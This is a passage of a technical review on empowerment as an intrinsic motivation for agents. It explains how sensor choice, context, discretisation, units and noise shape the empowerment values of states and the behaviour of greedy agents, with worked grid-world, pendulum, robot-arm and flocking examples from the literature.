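Under the greedy rule, these maps imply that the agent avoids a fixed box whether or not it sees the box, ignores a pushable box it doesn't see, and approaches a pushable box it sees. Klyubin and colleagues calculated the maps but did not simulate an agent following the rule.

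The avoidance is weak, because the range from 5.86 to 5.93 bits is only the difference between 58 and 61 reachable cells. An agent beside a fixed box loses the box's own cell and the two farthest cells in the line behind it, because walking round the box takes two extra steps. An agent that is not in line with the box loses at most the box's own cell. So a greedy agent beside the box steps out of line with it. Most cells within five steps of the box have the same score, so the agent then wanders among them if it breaks ties at random. Once it is more than five steps away, it does not come back.

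With a horizon of two steps, an agent that starts next to the box can reach 11 cells without touching it. If the box is fixed, these are the only outcomes, so empowerment is log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits with either sensor. If the box is pushable, there are 5 further outcomes in which it has moved, which makes 16, or 4 bits, when the sensor includes the box's position. However, 3 of those 5 leave the agent in a cell that it could also have reached without pushing. A sensor that gives only the agent's position therefore distinguishes just 13 outcomes, or 3.70 bits, the same as on open ground. As Salge and colleagues point out in their survey, seeing the box only lets the agent distinguish states of the world that it could already bring about.

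Sensing the fixed box adds nothing because its position cannot vary. A variable the agent cannot influence can add something only if it varies, as the indicator on the panel with crossed wires does.

An object can influence an agent even if the agent's sensor leaves it out. When the agent senses only its own position, the fixed box still affects it by limiting the positions it can reach. The agent cannot detect the pushable box, because that box never blocks its way.

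Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, gives a general form of this limit. He divides the path from action to sensor reading into a motor channel, from the action to the state of the world, and a sensor channel, from that state to the reading. By the data-processing inequality, empowerment cannot exceed the capacity of either channel. It can be far below both capacities if the agent's actions mainly affect things its sensor does not register.

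A designer can use the choice of sensor to direct an agent without writing a reward function. A location sensor made the agents in the block world seek influence over their own location, and a sensor that gives only the position of the box would make an agent seek influence over the box instead. With a horizon of two steps, an agent next to the box could then produce three different readings, so its empowerment would be 1.58 bits, while an agent more than two steps away would have 0 bits. But the greedy rule would not lead a distant agent to the box, because all the cells around the agent would score zero.

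### What the agent knows before it acts

In the calculation, an agent uses its sensors both to detect what state it is in before it acts and to register the result afterwards. Researchers call the information available beforehand the context. In the box experiment, the calculation always started from a known state, and only the reading of the result changed.

Salge and colleagues illustrate the role of context with an agent on a large grid. It can move up, down, left or right, and its sensor gives its coordinates after the move. If the agent knows where it started, the four moves lead to four predictable readings, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it started, the new coordinates do not reveal which way it moved, so it has no empowerment.

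Partial knowledge gives a value in between. Suppose that opposite edges of the grid join up and the agent is equally likely to start in any cell. If it knows its column but not its row, it can recognise a move left or right, but it cannot tell a move up from one down. That leaves three distinguishable results, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

The same order holds in general:

context-free empowerment ≤ contextual empowerment ≤ fully informed empowerment

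Context-free empowerment assumes that the agent knows only how likely each starting state is. The other two values are averages over the situations that the agent can tell apart. To see why the order holds, let K be the context, and suppose at first that the agent chooses its actions without looking at K. Then

I(A; S) ≤ I(A; S, K) = I(A; S | K)

The inequality holds because an extra reading cannot reduce the information about the action. The equality holds because K on its own gives no information about an action chosen independently of it. If the agent may also use a different distribution over actions for each value of K, the average may rise further but cannot fall. The same argument applies when a more detailed context replaces K.

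These two steps match two benefits of context that Capdepuy distinguishes. Knowing the starting state helps the agent recognise the effects of its actions and lets it choose actions that suit the situation. The lost agent gains only the first benefit, because the same four moves are equally good in every cell.

Capdepuy gives the example of a corridor of three cells in which the agent can step left, step right or stay. An agent that knows its position has 1 bit of empowerment at either end and 1.58 bits in the middle, so it prefers the middle. If it knows only that it is equally likely to be at either end, it has 0.58 bits instead of 1. Coarser sensing of an action's result can reverse the ranking of two states, whereas a coarser context, which tells the agent less about its current state, can merge them so that it cannot rank them.

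The context can leave out some details of the world. Salge and colleagues note that two states can share a description without any loss if every action has the same effect on the sensor in both. In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues tested whether a robot could discover a useful context from its own data. They laid a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a desk, where it tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds and then measured the distance ahead with an infrared sensor. After every 200 actions, they put a book in front of the robot for the next 100. The book changed how the angle of the head affected the reading, but the robot had no sensor for the book itself.

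The researchers then searched for a two-state memory, updated from the robot's actions and readings, that maximised its empowerment. They gave the search no information about the book. Whenever knowing about the book would have raised empowerment noticeably, the best memories generally raised it by nearly as much, so they tracked whether the book was there. Klyubin and colleagues had arranged the experiment so that only the book would matter, and the robot moved at random throughout. The test therefore shows that a robot can learn a relevant context in a simple setting, but not how that context would change its behaviour.

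### Choosing the sensor by maximising empowerment

The sensor itself can also be chosen by maximising empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues did with an evolutionary search in the same 2008 paper. Their agent could move in four directions or wait on an unbounded grid, where a source at the centre gave off a signal that weakened with distance. The agent carried up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around it, each within 10 cells of it horizontally and vertically. Its sensor reported only which detector received the strongest signal and was therefore nearest to the source.

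For each starting distance from the source, the search found the detector arrangement that maximised four-step empowerment minus a penalty of 0.001 per detector. The agent can reach 41 cells in four steps, which would give it 5.36 bits of empowerment if it could tell them all apart. Twenty detectors give at most 20 different readings, or 4.32 bits. The sensor was therefore the narrower of Capdepuy's two channels, and the search had to find the most useful way to group the cells.

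The best arrangement of detectors depended on distance. Up to 11 cells, the detectors formed a compact cluster, and the reading roughly gave the agent's position relative to the source in two dimensions. From 12 cells on, they formed an arc, and the reading gave only the direction of the source. With an arc, walking straight towards the source hardly changes the reading, so nearly all of the agent's empowerment comes from moving sideways.

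Klyubin and colleagues compare the switch to a phase transition, such as water freezing. Arcs already appeared in the evolving population at shorter distances, but they had less empowerment than the clusters and took over only once the clusters lost this advantage. The distance at which the switch happens may depend on the limit on where detectors could go as well as on the signal, because at a starting distance of 11 cells or more, the source lies outside the area in which the search could place them.

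In related runs, the search found almost the same best sensors each time for agents far from the source. For agents near the source, it found various clusters with equal empowerment.

When the researchers instead fixed the sensor and evolved the actions, they found many very different sets of actions that were equally good. Each action was a jump to a nearby cell. They argue that an agent can make up for differences between sets by choosing freely among its actions, whereas a sensor has to fit how information is spread through the environment. They expect real bodies to be less flexible, because differences in energy use and mechanical limits would favour some actions over others.

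With this approach, the designer still decides where the agent starts, what kinds of detector the search can use and how heavily each one is penalised. Some penalty or limit is necessary because an agent that could add sensors freely would have no reason to leave any out.

### Selecting what a robot arm should control

In machine learning, designers often select a few variables from the state and reward the agent for influencing them. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Mutual Information-based State-Control for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a simulated robot arm and an object on a table. The reward was the mutual information between the gripper's state and a chosen property of the object. The arm received no reward for completing any task.

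When the chosen property was the object's position, its estimated mutual information with the gripper's position rose from 0.003 to 0.164 during training. When it was the object's rotation, the estimate rose from 0.017 to 0.461. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the arm learned different skills in the two cases. But the comparison gives each arm's score only for the property it trained on, so it does not show whether the arm that learned to control rotation also got better at controlling position. With some choices the arm learned nothing. For example, the estimate stayed close to zero when the reward linked the gripper's velocity to the object's velocity.

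The behaviour also depended on what was physically possible. The arm learned to push the object around the table in an environment designed for pushing, and to pick it up in one designed for lifting. The researchers also rewarded a wheeled robot for mutual information between its left and right wheels, and it learned to keep its balance and drive in a straight line.

This reward is closer to effective than to potential empowerment, because it measures what happens under the policy the arm actually follows. Zhao and colleagues prove that the reward equals the mutual information between the action and the object's state if each action produces a different gripper state and the relation between action and gripper state is smooth.

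The agent's behaviour depends on more than which variables are selected. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need"), which trains a collection of skills so that a classifier can tell from the resulting states which skill the robot is using. When they gave the classifier only the object's state, the robot arm mostly pushed or flicked the object and rarely picked it up. When they trained the arm with their own reward first and DIAYN afterwards, it picked the object up and moved it to different places depending on the skill. Flicking the object already makes the skills distinguishable, so DIAYN alone offers little extra reward for learning the harder movement of picking it up.

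In more recent work, researchers still choose which variables to count. In the 2026 Crafter experiment, Ji and colleagues counted only the agent's influence over its inventory, so walking somewhere new raised the score only if it affected what the inventory could contain later.

A designer who counts an object's rotation but leaves out its position supplies some knowledge of what the agent's observations mean. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe intrinsic motivation as not depending on any such prior knowledge.

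Zhao and colleagues propose automating the selection. They let the arm move at random and estimate how much information its actions carry about each variable. The gripper's position scored highest, at 0.202, so they classified it as something the arm already controls. The object's position scored lowest, at 0.000, and they proposed it as something the arm should learn to control. The method's weakness is that a variable can also score zero because the arm can never change it, so random movements do not distinguish an object the arm has yet to learn to grip from one bolted to the table.

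### Groups that sense their own direction

When several agents share a world, the sensor also affects how they treat one another. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, the sensor is a matrix C that turns the agent's future state X into the reading Y = C X. For a pendulum whose state is an angle and a speed, C = (1 0) keeps the angle and drops the speed.

A sensor that gives one number has at most one channel in the linear approximation. For a single agent, this rules out the ranking reversals that come from spreading power over a second channel. In a group, the other agents' actions add noise, so the power of those actions can still affect the ranking.

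The researchers tested two kinds of group and gave each agent a sensor for its own angle only, so the experiments do not compare different choices of C. In one, an elastic tendon linked the tips of two pendulums, each with its own motor. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum usually reached the upright position and held the other back. When the motors were similar and strong enough, both pendulums could balance upright together. If the right-hand agent instead maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left-hand pendulum reached the top with weaker motors than it could on its own.

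The other group was a simulated flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and could steer. The model turned each agent towards the average direction of its neighbours. Without further control, the whole flock soon moved the same way, and the agents' average empowerment fell because their neighbours kept turning them back to the shared direction. When each agent maximised its own empowerment over its direction, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

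A possible explanation is that an agent moving against its neighbours resembles an upright pendulum. If it turns slightly to either side, its neighbours' influence turns it further, so slight steering has a large effect. This would also fit a variant with 100 agents, in which one was the leader and all the others maximised its empowerment. The others lined up with each other, and the leader moved in the opposite direction.

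The researchers expect different sensors to produce different patterns, and they compare their flock with a 2019 model by Charlesworth and Turner. In that model, each agent sees the others through a simple retina and tries to keep as many different future views available as it can. Those agents stay together and move in the same direction. The contrast suggests that the sensor matters, but the models also differ in their actions, dynamics and the quantity the agents maximise.

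### Groups that sense how crowded their surroundings are

Capdepuy's thesis gives a more direct comparison, because he changed the sensor and kept the rest of the world the same. His agents live on a grid whose opposite edges join, and each can move in four directions or stay where it is. They sense only whether other agents are nearby, not their own positions.

The choice of sensor affects whether an agent benefits from having others nearby. On open ground, an agent that senses its location has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of empowerment over one step, and another agent can only get in its way. An agent that senses only the presence of others has 0 bits when it is alone, because its reading never changes. It needs other agents within range, but too many would leave it no room to move.

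In one experiment, Capdepuy searched for the arrangement of 50 agents on a 10 by 10 grid that gave them the most empowerment over one step. He tried two sensors. The directional sensor registers separately whether there are agents to the north, south, east and west, and the counting sensor gives only the number of agents in the eight surrounding cells.

With the directional sensor, the search arrived at a chessboard pattern. An agent that stays in place has no one directly beside it. If it moves west, it has agents to the north, south and west, but not to the east, in the cell it just left. Each of the other moves leaves a different side empty, so all five actions give different readings and the agent has 2.32 bits of empowerment, the maximum for five actions.

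With the counting sensor, the search produced parallel lines of agents. An agent in a line counts two neighbours if it stays and five if it steps out sideways, and its neighbours block it from moving along the line. It can therefore get only two readings, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. The chessboard would also give these agents 1 bit, with counts of four and three, so the sensor does not fully determine the pattern. Capdepuy suggests that the search finds the lines more easily because two and five are easier to tell apart while the arrangement is still irregular.

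The sensor's effect also depends on what the agents know beforehand. In another test, Capdepuy calculated the empowerment of randomly wandering agents at different levels of crowding. With the counting sensor, context-free empowerment was zero at every level. When each agent could use its current count as context, its empowerment was positive and peaked at an intermediate level of crowding. With the directional sensor, context-free empowerment peaked at the same level of crowding for all three sensor ranges he tried. With context, the level at which empowerment peaked depended on the range.

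These searches optimised the whole group, whereas an empowerment-maximising agent acts for itself. Capdepuy tested 1,000 such selfish agents on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Their longer-range sensor measured the average density around the agent and whether the density in each direction was above or below that average. Each agent moved towards the readings that had offered the most empowerment in the previous round. The agents formed many structures, from dense clusters to evenly spread patterns, and had 0.53 to 0.60 bits of empowerment, compared with 0.40 bits for agents that moved at random. Agents that followed a shared rule, which Capdepuy evolved to benefit the whole group, formed a striped pattern and had 1.38 bits. The selfish agents did worse than these because an agent that moves closer to others to increase its own empowerment can take away their room to move.

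## How do resolution, units and noise in the state description matter?

After choosing the variables in an agent's sensor, a designer still has to decide how precisely to record them. Salge and colleagues show in their survey that rounding alone can make an agent prefer some positions to others. In their example, an agent on a line that is the same everywhere can move 0.2 in either direction, and the calculation rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has 0 bits.

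Under the greedy rule, an agent at 1.4 moves to 1.6 because 1.2 scores zero. It then moves back to 1.4 because the other position it can reach from 1.6 also scores zero, so it keeps crossing the rounding boundary forever. If the designer rounds down instead, the boundaries fall on the whole numbers, and the agent has 1 bit of empowerment at 1.0 and 0 bits at 1.5.

The horizon also affects which places score well. In four moves from 1.0, the agent can end at 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 or 1.8, which ordinary rounding reduces to three different numbers. From 1.5 it can end at 0.7, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9 or 2.3, which round to only two, so 1.0 scores higher than 1.5 at this horizon. Any two places on the line differ by at most one distinguishable outcome, so the effect shrinks as the horizon grows. At 99 steps the counts are 40 and 41, a difference of less than 0.04 bits, but a greedy agent still acts on it.

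### When the boundary is real

Whether the preference for 1.5 is a mistake depends on the agent's sensor. A robot that finds its position by reading numbers painted on floor tiles can produce two readings at the edge of a tile and only one in the middle. In their 2012 paper on the pendulum, Salge and colleagues point out that if the bins match the real sensor's steps, a calculation with bins may be more accurate than one that assumes continuous readings. If the bins exist only in the designer's program, the preference is an artefact. A simple check is to shift all the boundaries by half a bin. If the agent's preferred positions move with them, the bins created the preference.

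A designer can vary the widths of the bins so that each receives about the same number of readings, which avoids leaving many bins empty. According to the survey, the designer should then use one set of bins for the whole world. If each state gets its own set, the empowerment values of different states are no longer comparable.

### Bins that are too fine

Bins less than 0.4 wide remove the artefact on the line, because the agent's two moves then always end in different bins and its empowerment is 1 bit everywhere. This is the right answer for a uniform line, but very fine bins also make empowerment equal everywhere in worlds that are not uniform. In a noiseless simulation of the pendulum that Jung and colleagues studied, for example, different sequences of torques will generally end in at least slightly different states. With fine enough bins, every starting position would therefore have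 the maximum empowerment of 6.97 bits, and the agent would have no reason to leave the bottom.

Fine bins can also inflate the empowerment estimate when the designer estimates the probabilities from samples. Suppose five actions have no effect and chance scatters the outcome over 1,000 bins. If the designer simulates each action once, the five outcomes will almost certainly land in five different bins. The estimated empowerment is then log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, although the true value is zero.

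In the 2012 paper, Salge and colleagues drew a pendulum's one-step empowerment map with 36 bins for the angle and varied the number of bins for the speed. When they ignored speed, the map was a simple wave. With two speed bins, one for each direction of motion, it began to show more structure, and with 20 it resembled the map from a method that uses no bins. They did not run an agent on these maps, so the comparison does not show how many bins the agent would need to balance the pendulum.

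In another comparison in the paper, the researchers kept the pendulum and the formula the same but estimated the effects of the pushes from 625 simulated samples instead of deriving them from the equations. The map closely resembled the exact one when the samples covered an even grid of pushes, but it was much noisier when the researchers drew the pushes at random. A pendulum controlled with the noisier map left the bottom but usually failed to stabilise at the top.

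### Why the modeller has to supply noise

If an agent can set a reading to any value between 0 and 1, and the sensor reports it exactly, empowerment has no upper limit. Choosing one of 1,000 parts of the interval conveys 9.97 bits, choosing one of a million conveys 19.93 bits, and the agent can always divide the interval more finely. Real systems always have some noise, which makes close values indistinguishable and keeps the capacity finite. A simulation has no natural noise level, so the modeller has to supply one.

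In the linear approximation used for the pendulum, the gain of a channel is the square of the effect of a unit push, divided by the variance of the noise. Halving the noise's standard deviation therefore multiplies every gain by four, which has the same effect as multiplying the motor power P by four. Changing the assumed noise can therefore reverse the agent's preference, just as a stronger motor can.

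In the earlier example with states X and Y, the agent prefers X when P is 1. If the designer halves the assumed noise without changing the motor, the agent prefers Y, just as it did when P rose to 4.

The effect of assuming far too little noise depends on the actions. With a finite list of actions, the empowerment map becomes flat, as it does when the motor is very strong. With continuous actions, every state's empowerment grows without limit as the assumed noise shrinks, but differences between states remain. If two states have the same number of channels, the difference settles at a fixed value that depends on the product of each state's channel gains. If one state has an extra channel, its lead keeps growing.

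### Metres and centimetres

The noise level also determines how much each variable counts. Suppose a unit push moves a trolley by 0.1 metres in one room and turns a wheel by 1 radian in another. The designer sets both P and the noise variance to 1 in whatever units the sensor uses. If the designer switches from metres to centimetres, the trolley moves by 10 units instead of 0.1. The effect is 100 times as large, so the gain is 10,000 times as large.

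| Units | Trolley room | Wheel room | Preferred room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres and radians | 0.007 bits | 0.50 bits | Wheel |
| Centimetres and radians | 3.33 bits | 0.50 bits | Trolley |
| Centimetres and degrees | 3.33 bits | 5.84 bits | Wheel |

The same thing happens if the trolley and the wheel are in one room and two motors share the power. With the wheel's angle in radians, water-filling assigns all the power to the wheel if the trolley's position is in metres, but 99.5 per cent to the trolley if it is in centimetres. With centimetres, the room's score depends almost entirely on whether the agent can move the trolley.

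The agent's preference changes because the designer converted the position to centimetres but left the noise variance at 1. That variance means a typical error of 1 metre under the first description and 1 centimetre under the second, so the switch made the sensor 100 times as precise. Converting the noise too would keep the typical error at 1 metre, or 100 centimetres, and make the variance 10,000. The larger effect and the larger noise would then cancel, and the gain would stay at 0.01.

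Salge and colleagues explain that rescaling a continuous variable, noise included, does not change mutual information, which is a difference between two entropies. Multiplying a reading by 100, for example, adds log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits to both entropies. Salge and colleagues use this to simplify the calculation when variables have different noise levels. They divide each variable by the standard deviation of its noise, so that every variable has a noise variance of 1. Empowerment stays the same because the gains now include the original noise levels.

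After this step, one unit of every variable equals its typical error. If the errors are 1 centimetre and 1 degree, moving the trolley by a centimetre counts as much as turning the wheel by a degree. The designer can measure these errors on a real robot, but has to choose them in a simulation without noise. That choice also sets how much each variable matters, even if the designer only meant to keep the result finite.

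Changing the units in the 2012 paper's pendulum model could reverse which position has more empowerment. The model uses a noise variance of 1 and records the angle in radians, which implies a typical error of about 57 degrees. With the 1-metre rod and 0.7-second pushes from the earlier comparison, the upright position has more empowerment at a power P of 0.1. Recording angle and speed in degrees, with the noise variance still at 1, would multiply every gain by about 3,283. The hanging position would then have more empowerment, at about 11.0 bits against 10.0 for the upright position. But in the exact solution for small swings, the upright position has more empowerment at every power, so the same change would not reverse the order.

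Coordinates can matter as well as units. Suppose an agent can push an object by 0.1 metres anywhere along a uniform track, and the designer records the logarithm of the object's distance from one end, with the same noise everywhere. Near 1 metre, the push changes the logarithm about ten times as much as it does near 10 metres, so its gain is about 100 times as high. The agent therefore prefers to be near that end of the track. That preference is correct if the sensor's error in metres grows in proportion to distance, but it is an artefact of the logarithm if the error in metres is the same everywhere.

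### Many outcomes in a small space

Empowerment depends on how many outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart, not on how far apart they are. Suppose an agent at a crossroads can take any of four roads to four different towns, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. At a workbench, it can move a pointer to any of 1,000 positions within a centimetre. If its sensor distinguishes them all, it has 9.97 bits there, so it prefers the workbench.

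In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that there is no limit to this. They construct a world in which an agent has K skills. Each skill takes it in one step to an end state of its own, where it stays for good. The sensor reading comes at a random time, as in their other calculations, so it shows the end state with probability g and the starting state otherwise. An end state identifies the skill with certainty, and the starting state gives no information about it. The agent's empowerment is therefore

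E = g log₂ K

The formula does not contain the positions of the end states, so they can all lie within a region of radius ε, however small.

Suppose the agent's reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Any two end states are at most 2ε apart, so their rewards differ by at most 2ε. Because the agent is in its end state at the reading with probability g, the average rewards of two skills differ by at most 2gε. With a million skills, a g of 0.95 and a radius ε of 0.001, the agent has about 19 bits of empowerment, but choosing the best skill instead of the worst raises its average reward by less than 0.002. With a continuous range of skills, its empowerment is infinite, but the limit on the gain stays the same.

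The theorem shows that this can happen in a specially constructed world, but it doesn't show how often it happens. It also assumes an exact sensor. If the end states lie on a line and the sensor has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10ε, the agent has at most 0.007 bits of empowerment, however many skills it has. A fixed noise level in suitable units therefore solves the problem, but the designer has to know which distances matter.

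Small differences are sometimes valuable too. Turning a safe's dial by a fraction of a millimetre may decide whether it opens, so a reward for opening it does not vary smoothly with the dial's position. Ji and colleagues prove that, in worlds with a finite number of states, empowerment guarantees a minimum average benefit from choosing the best skill for a random reward. Their proof assumes that each state's reward is drawn independently, so neighbouring positions are no more likely to have similar rewards than distant ones.

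### Descriptions learned from images

A designer can also let a neural network learn the state description. In *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019) did this for a simulated pendulum that the agent saw only as 64-by-64-pixel images. Two consecutive images show the pendulum's angle and speed. One network compressed the two images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and another compressed the agent's sequence of actions. A third learned, for each starting state, a table of how the compressed actions affect the later latent state. This gave the same linear form as in the earlier pendulum work, so they could calculate empowerment with water-filling.

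They again assumed a noise variance of 1, but this time in the latent space, whose units depend on training. If the network multiplied every latent number by ten and divided by ten when reconstructing the image, the reconstructions would be just as good, but every gain would be 100 times as high. Training also penalises errors in predicting the latent state, which favours smaller numbers, and they added further constraints on the latent values. The weight of each of these terms therefore helps determine the effective noise level.

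The empowerment map learned from images looked similar to one calculated from the pendulum's known equations, though Zhao and colleagues compared the two only by eye. An agent trained with empowerment as its only reward swung the pendulum up and balanced it. In a map they computed for a ball in a box with two tunnels, empowerment was lower in the corners and inside the tunnels than in the open.

### Rewarding distance instead of difference

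Methods that teach an agent distinguishable skills can run into the same problem as the workbench example. A robot can satisfy the objective with many slightly different poses, because mutual information does not increase when the differences get larger. Seohong Park and co-authors introduced two methods that reward distance instead, LSD in 2022 and METRA in 2024. Both give each skill z a direction in a learned space and reward the agent for moving that way:

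reward = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Here φ is the learned map from states to points in that space, and s and s′ are consecutive states. Without a constraint, the network could increase the reward by stretching the space. LSD therefore limits the distance between two states in the learned space to their distance in the original state description, while METRA limits it to one unit per time step.

These rules keep the reward bounded in Ji and colleagues' world. If the skill directions have length 1 and average to zero, the average LSD reward per attempt is at most ε, because all the end states lie within ε of one point. The METRA reward is at most 1, because the agent makes only one move. Adding more skills doesn't raise either limit.

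LSD depends on units, since the same movement counts as 100 times as far when position is recorded in centimetres instead of metres. METRA measures distance in time steps, so the units of position do not matter, but the length of a time step and the agent's speed do.

A later method, Contrastive Successor Features, combines the two approaches. It uses a reward of the same form but learns the map φ by maximising a lower bound on mutual information. In *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) prove that under idealised conditions this method recovers the environment's true variables up to a linear transformation, even from images. One condition is that the agent's skills are diverse enough for an ideal observer to identify each skill from the change in state it produces. They also report that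 the method recovers the variables in simulated control tasks.

Recovering a state space up to a linear transformation does not fix its units. The transformation can multiply one variable by 100 and leave the others unchanged, as when that variable is converted from metres to centimetres. If a designer computed empowerment in the recovered space with a fixed noise level, the agent's preferences could still depend on the scale that training happened to produce.

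Ji and colleagues connect empowerment with distance in another way, using a variant of their measure in which the agent picks a new skill at random intervals. The variant measures the first skill's influence on later states. They prove that this influence equals the average amount by which committing to the first skill reduces "temporal distance", a measure of how long it takes to reach a state. On the grids with a wall and one opening, the variant again gives high values at the opening. It is still mutual information, however, so it doesn't rule out the small-region problem. In their constructed world, the agent can never leave an end state, so two end states can be almost touching in space but infinitely far apart in temporal distance.

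### Noise that depends on where the agent is

The calculations above use the same noise in every state. If some states are noisier than others, that alone gives the agent a reason to avoid the noisier ones. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, Salge, Glackin and Polani extended the fast linear method to such cases. For each starting state, they simulate many action sequences, fit a linear relation between actions and readings, and treat the remaining scatter as noise.

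The researchers tested this with two disc-shaped agents, each with a radius of 15 centimetres, on a flat surface. The first agent accelerates constantly and chooses only its direction, turning by up to 45 degrees at each step. Its sensor gives the agent's position and velocity after four steps. The second agent starts out heading towards the first and either turns at random, moves in a straight line, or stays fixed in place. For each starting position, the researchers simulated 625 action sequences ten times each.

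When the second agent moved at random, the first agent's empowerment fell substantially in places where a collision was possible but not certain. The same actions could lead to different results there, depending on what the other agent did. Empowerment fell much less when the second agent moved in a straight line or stayed fixed, so the collision itself was not the main cause of the loss.

Under the greedy rule, this led to different behaviour. When the other agent moved in a straight line, the first agent collided with it from most starting positions. When the other agent moved at random, the first agent usually steered away, and only three of its trajectories ended in a collision. The researchers had not instructed it to avoid obstacles.

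Collisions could raise empowerment. The simulated discs are elastic, so two that overlap push each other apart, and the first agent can use the extra speed to reach more places. The effect was weaker when the second agent was unpredictable, because the first agent could predict less accurately where the push would take it. Salge and colleagues add that if collisions damaged the agent's motors, it would avoid predictable neighbours too.

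This method can also treat predictable effects as partly random. If the agent's actions have a perfectly predictable but nonlinear effect, the linear fit leaves some scatter, which the calculation counts as noise. This may explain part of the smaller loss near predictable obstacles.

The noise also depends on what the agent knows. The researchers emphasise that another agent's behaviour is noise to the extent that the first agent's model fails to predict it, even if that behaviour is predetermined. In the short term, an empowerment-maximising agent avoids a neighbour it cannot predict. The researchers speculate that with a longer horizon, the agent might approach the neighbour to learn how it behaves, because a better model would raise the agent's empowerment in later encounters.

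## Once the settings are known, can the behaviour be predicted?

Once every setting is fixed, each state of the world has a definite empowerment value, which a designer can in principle compute. The agent's behaviour is harder to predict because it also depends on how the agent uses these values, how it estimates them and what it believes about the world. The best rule of thumb for the values themselves is that states with high empowerment tend to be central, meaning that many other states are only a few steps away.

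### Central states

In the 2005 maze, cells with a short average distance to the others tended to have high empowerment. Salge and colleagues point out in their survey that a local calculation therefore gave information about a global property.

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv tested the link further in 2008. They treated each world as a network with a node for every state and an arrow for every action, and compared empowerment with closeness centrality, which is high for nodes with short paths to all the others. They studied a grid with a pushable box, where a state consists of the positions of the agent and the box, and random networks in which a few nodes have very many links. According to Salge and colleagues, the results gave strong signs that local calculations reflect some global features of these worlds. In the box world, the link did not hold when the box lay beyond the agent's horizon.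 In 2013, nobody could say in general which worlds have such a link, but Salge and colleagues suspected that it requires a world to have a similar structure throughout.

Even in a simple world, the most central cells can have low empowerment. Suppose that a straight corridor of ten cells joins two rooms of 9 by 9 cells, opening into the middle of a wall at each end. The agent can move in four directions or wait, and it senses its position. The two middle cells of the corridor have the shortest average distance to all other cells. With a horizon of 3 steps, the agent can reach only 7 cells from there but 25 from the middle of a room, so the most central cells tie for the lowest score on the map. With a horizon of 18 steps, it can reach all 172 cells from the middle of the corridor but only 107 from the middle of a room. Centrality is a good guide to empowerment at this horizon, as it was for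 the doorways that scored highest at long horizons.

### Empowerment as a radius

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove a more general connection, which also holds in random and continuous worlds. They consider every policy the agent could follow from a state s. Each policy gives a probability distribution p over the states in which the agent might later find itself. Their theorem says that

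E(s) = min over q of max over p of D(p‖q)

where q can be any distribution over later states, and D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average number of extra bits that someone needs to record outcomes drawn from p with a code designed for q.

Suppose the agent can bring about any of four outcomes with certainty, and a forecaster has to assign probabilities to them without knowing the agent's plan. The best forecast gives each outcome a probability of one quarter, so the forecaster's log loss is 2 bits whatever the agent does. Giving one outcome a higher probability would raise the loss above 2 bits for at least one of the others. The agent's empowerment is the smallest loss the forecaster can guarantee, log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

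The best forecast is like the centre of the smallest circle that encloses a set of points, and empowerment is like the circle's radius. By the theorem, every skill in the agent's best plan lies on the edge of the circle, and none produces a mixture of what other policies could achieve.

The centre in this theorem is a list of probabilities, so it need not correspond to any place in the world. A state has high empowerment if the distributions the agent can reach from it lie far apart. A designer cannot use the theorem to find such a state without calculating the reachable distributions.

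Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of centre with the 5 by 5 grid in which their agent fetched a key from the top of a hallway and took it to the centre. The agent starts at the bottom of the hallway, in the middle column. It can move in four directions, stay where it is, and pick up or drop the key at the top. The central cell was worth much more to the agent with the key than without it.

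In a simplified version of this grid, the hallway is the whole middle column and the key opens the other 20 cells. The sensor gives the agent's position and whether it has the key, and the horizon is 3 steps. The agent can bring about 4 outcomes from the start, and this number rises to 5, 6, 9 and 13 as it moves up the hallway. It is 17 once the agent has the key, 21 one cell further down and 22 in the centre. In the central cell, the agent therefore has 6 possible outcomes on the way up and 22 on the way back. Because the count rises at every step, even the greedy rule leads the agent to the key and back to the centre in this version.

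### More destinations, less empowerment

The theorem also explains why access to more places does not always mean more empowerment. Ji and colleagues compare two states. The agent can reach either of two end states without fail from the first. It can aim for any of three from the second, but it reaches the intended one only 77 per cent of the time and otherwise lands in one of the other two. If the sensor gives only the end state, the first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.57 bits, so an empowerment-maximising agent prefers the first, although counting destinations would predict the second.

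Ji and colleagues use this pair of states to show that the state with more empowerment can be less useful to an agent that later receives a random reward. In their calculation, choosing the best skill gives a higher average reward with three destinations than with two, but the rewards are also more variable when there are three. If all end states have rewards with the same variance, the two reliable destinations give a slightly higher average, at 0.56 standard deviations against 0.55. With a small change, to a success rate of 80 per cent, the three destinations again give more, at 0.59 standard deviations, although their empowerment is still only 0.66 bits.

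### From a map to a route

Even an exact map is not enough to predict where a greedy agent will end up, because the agent compares only the states it can reach with its next action. Suppose one of the two rooms joined by the corridor has only 3 by 3 cells, and the agent starts there with a horizon of 3 steps. It moves to the cell beside the corridor, from which it can reach 12 cells. One step into the corridor it could reach only 11, and further along only 7, so it stays at the entrance for ever, although it could reach 25 cells from the middle of the large room.

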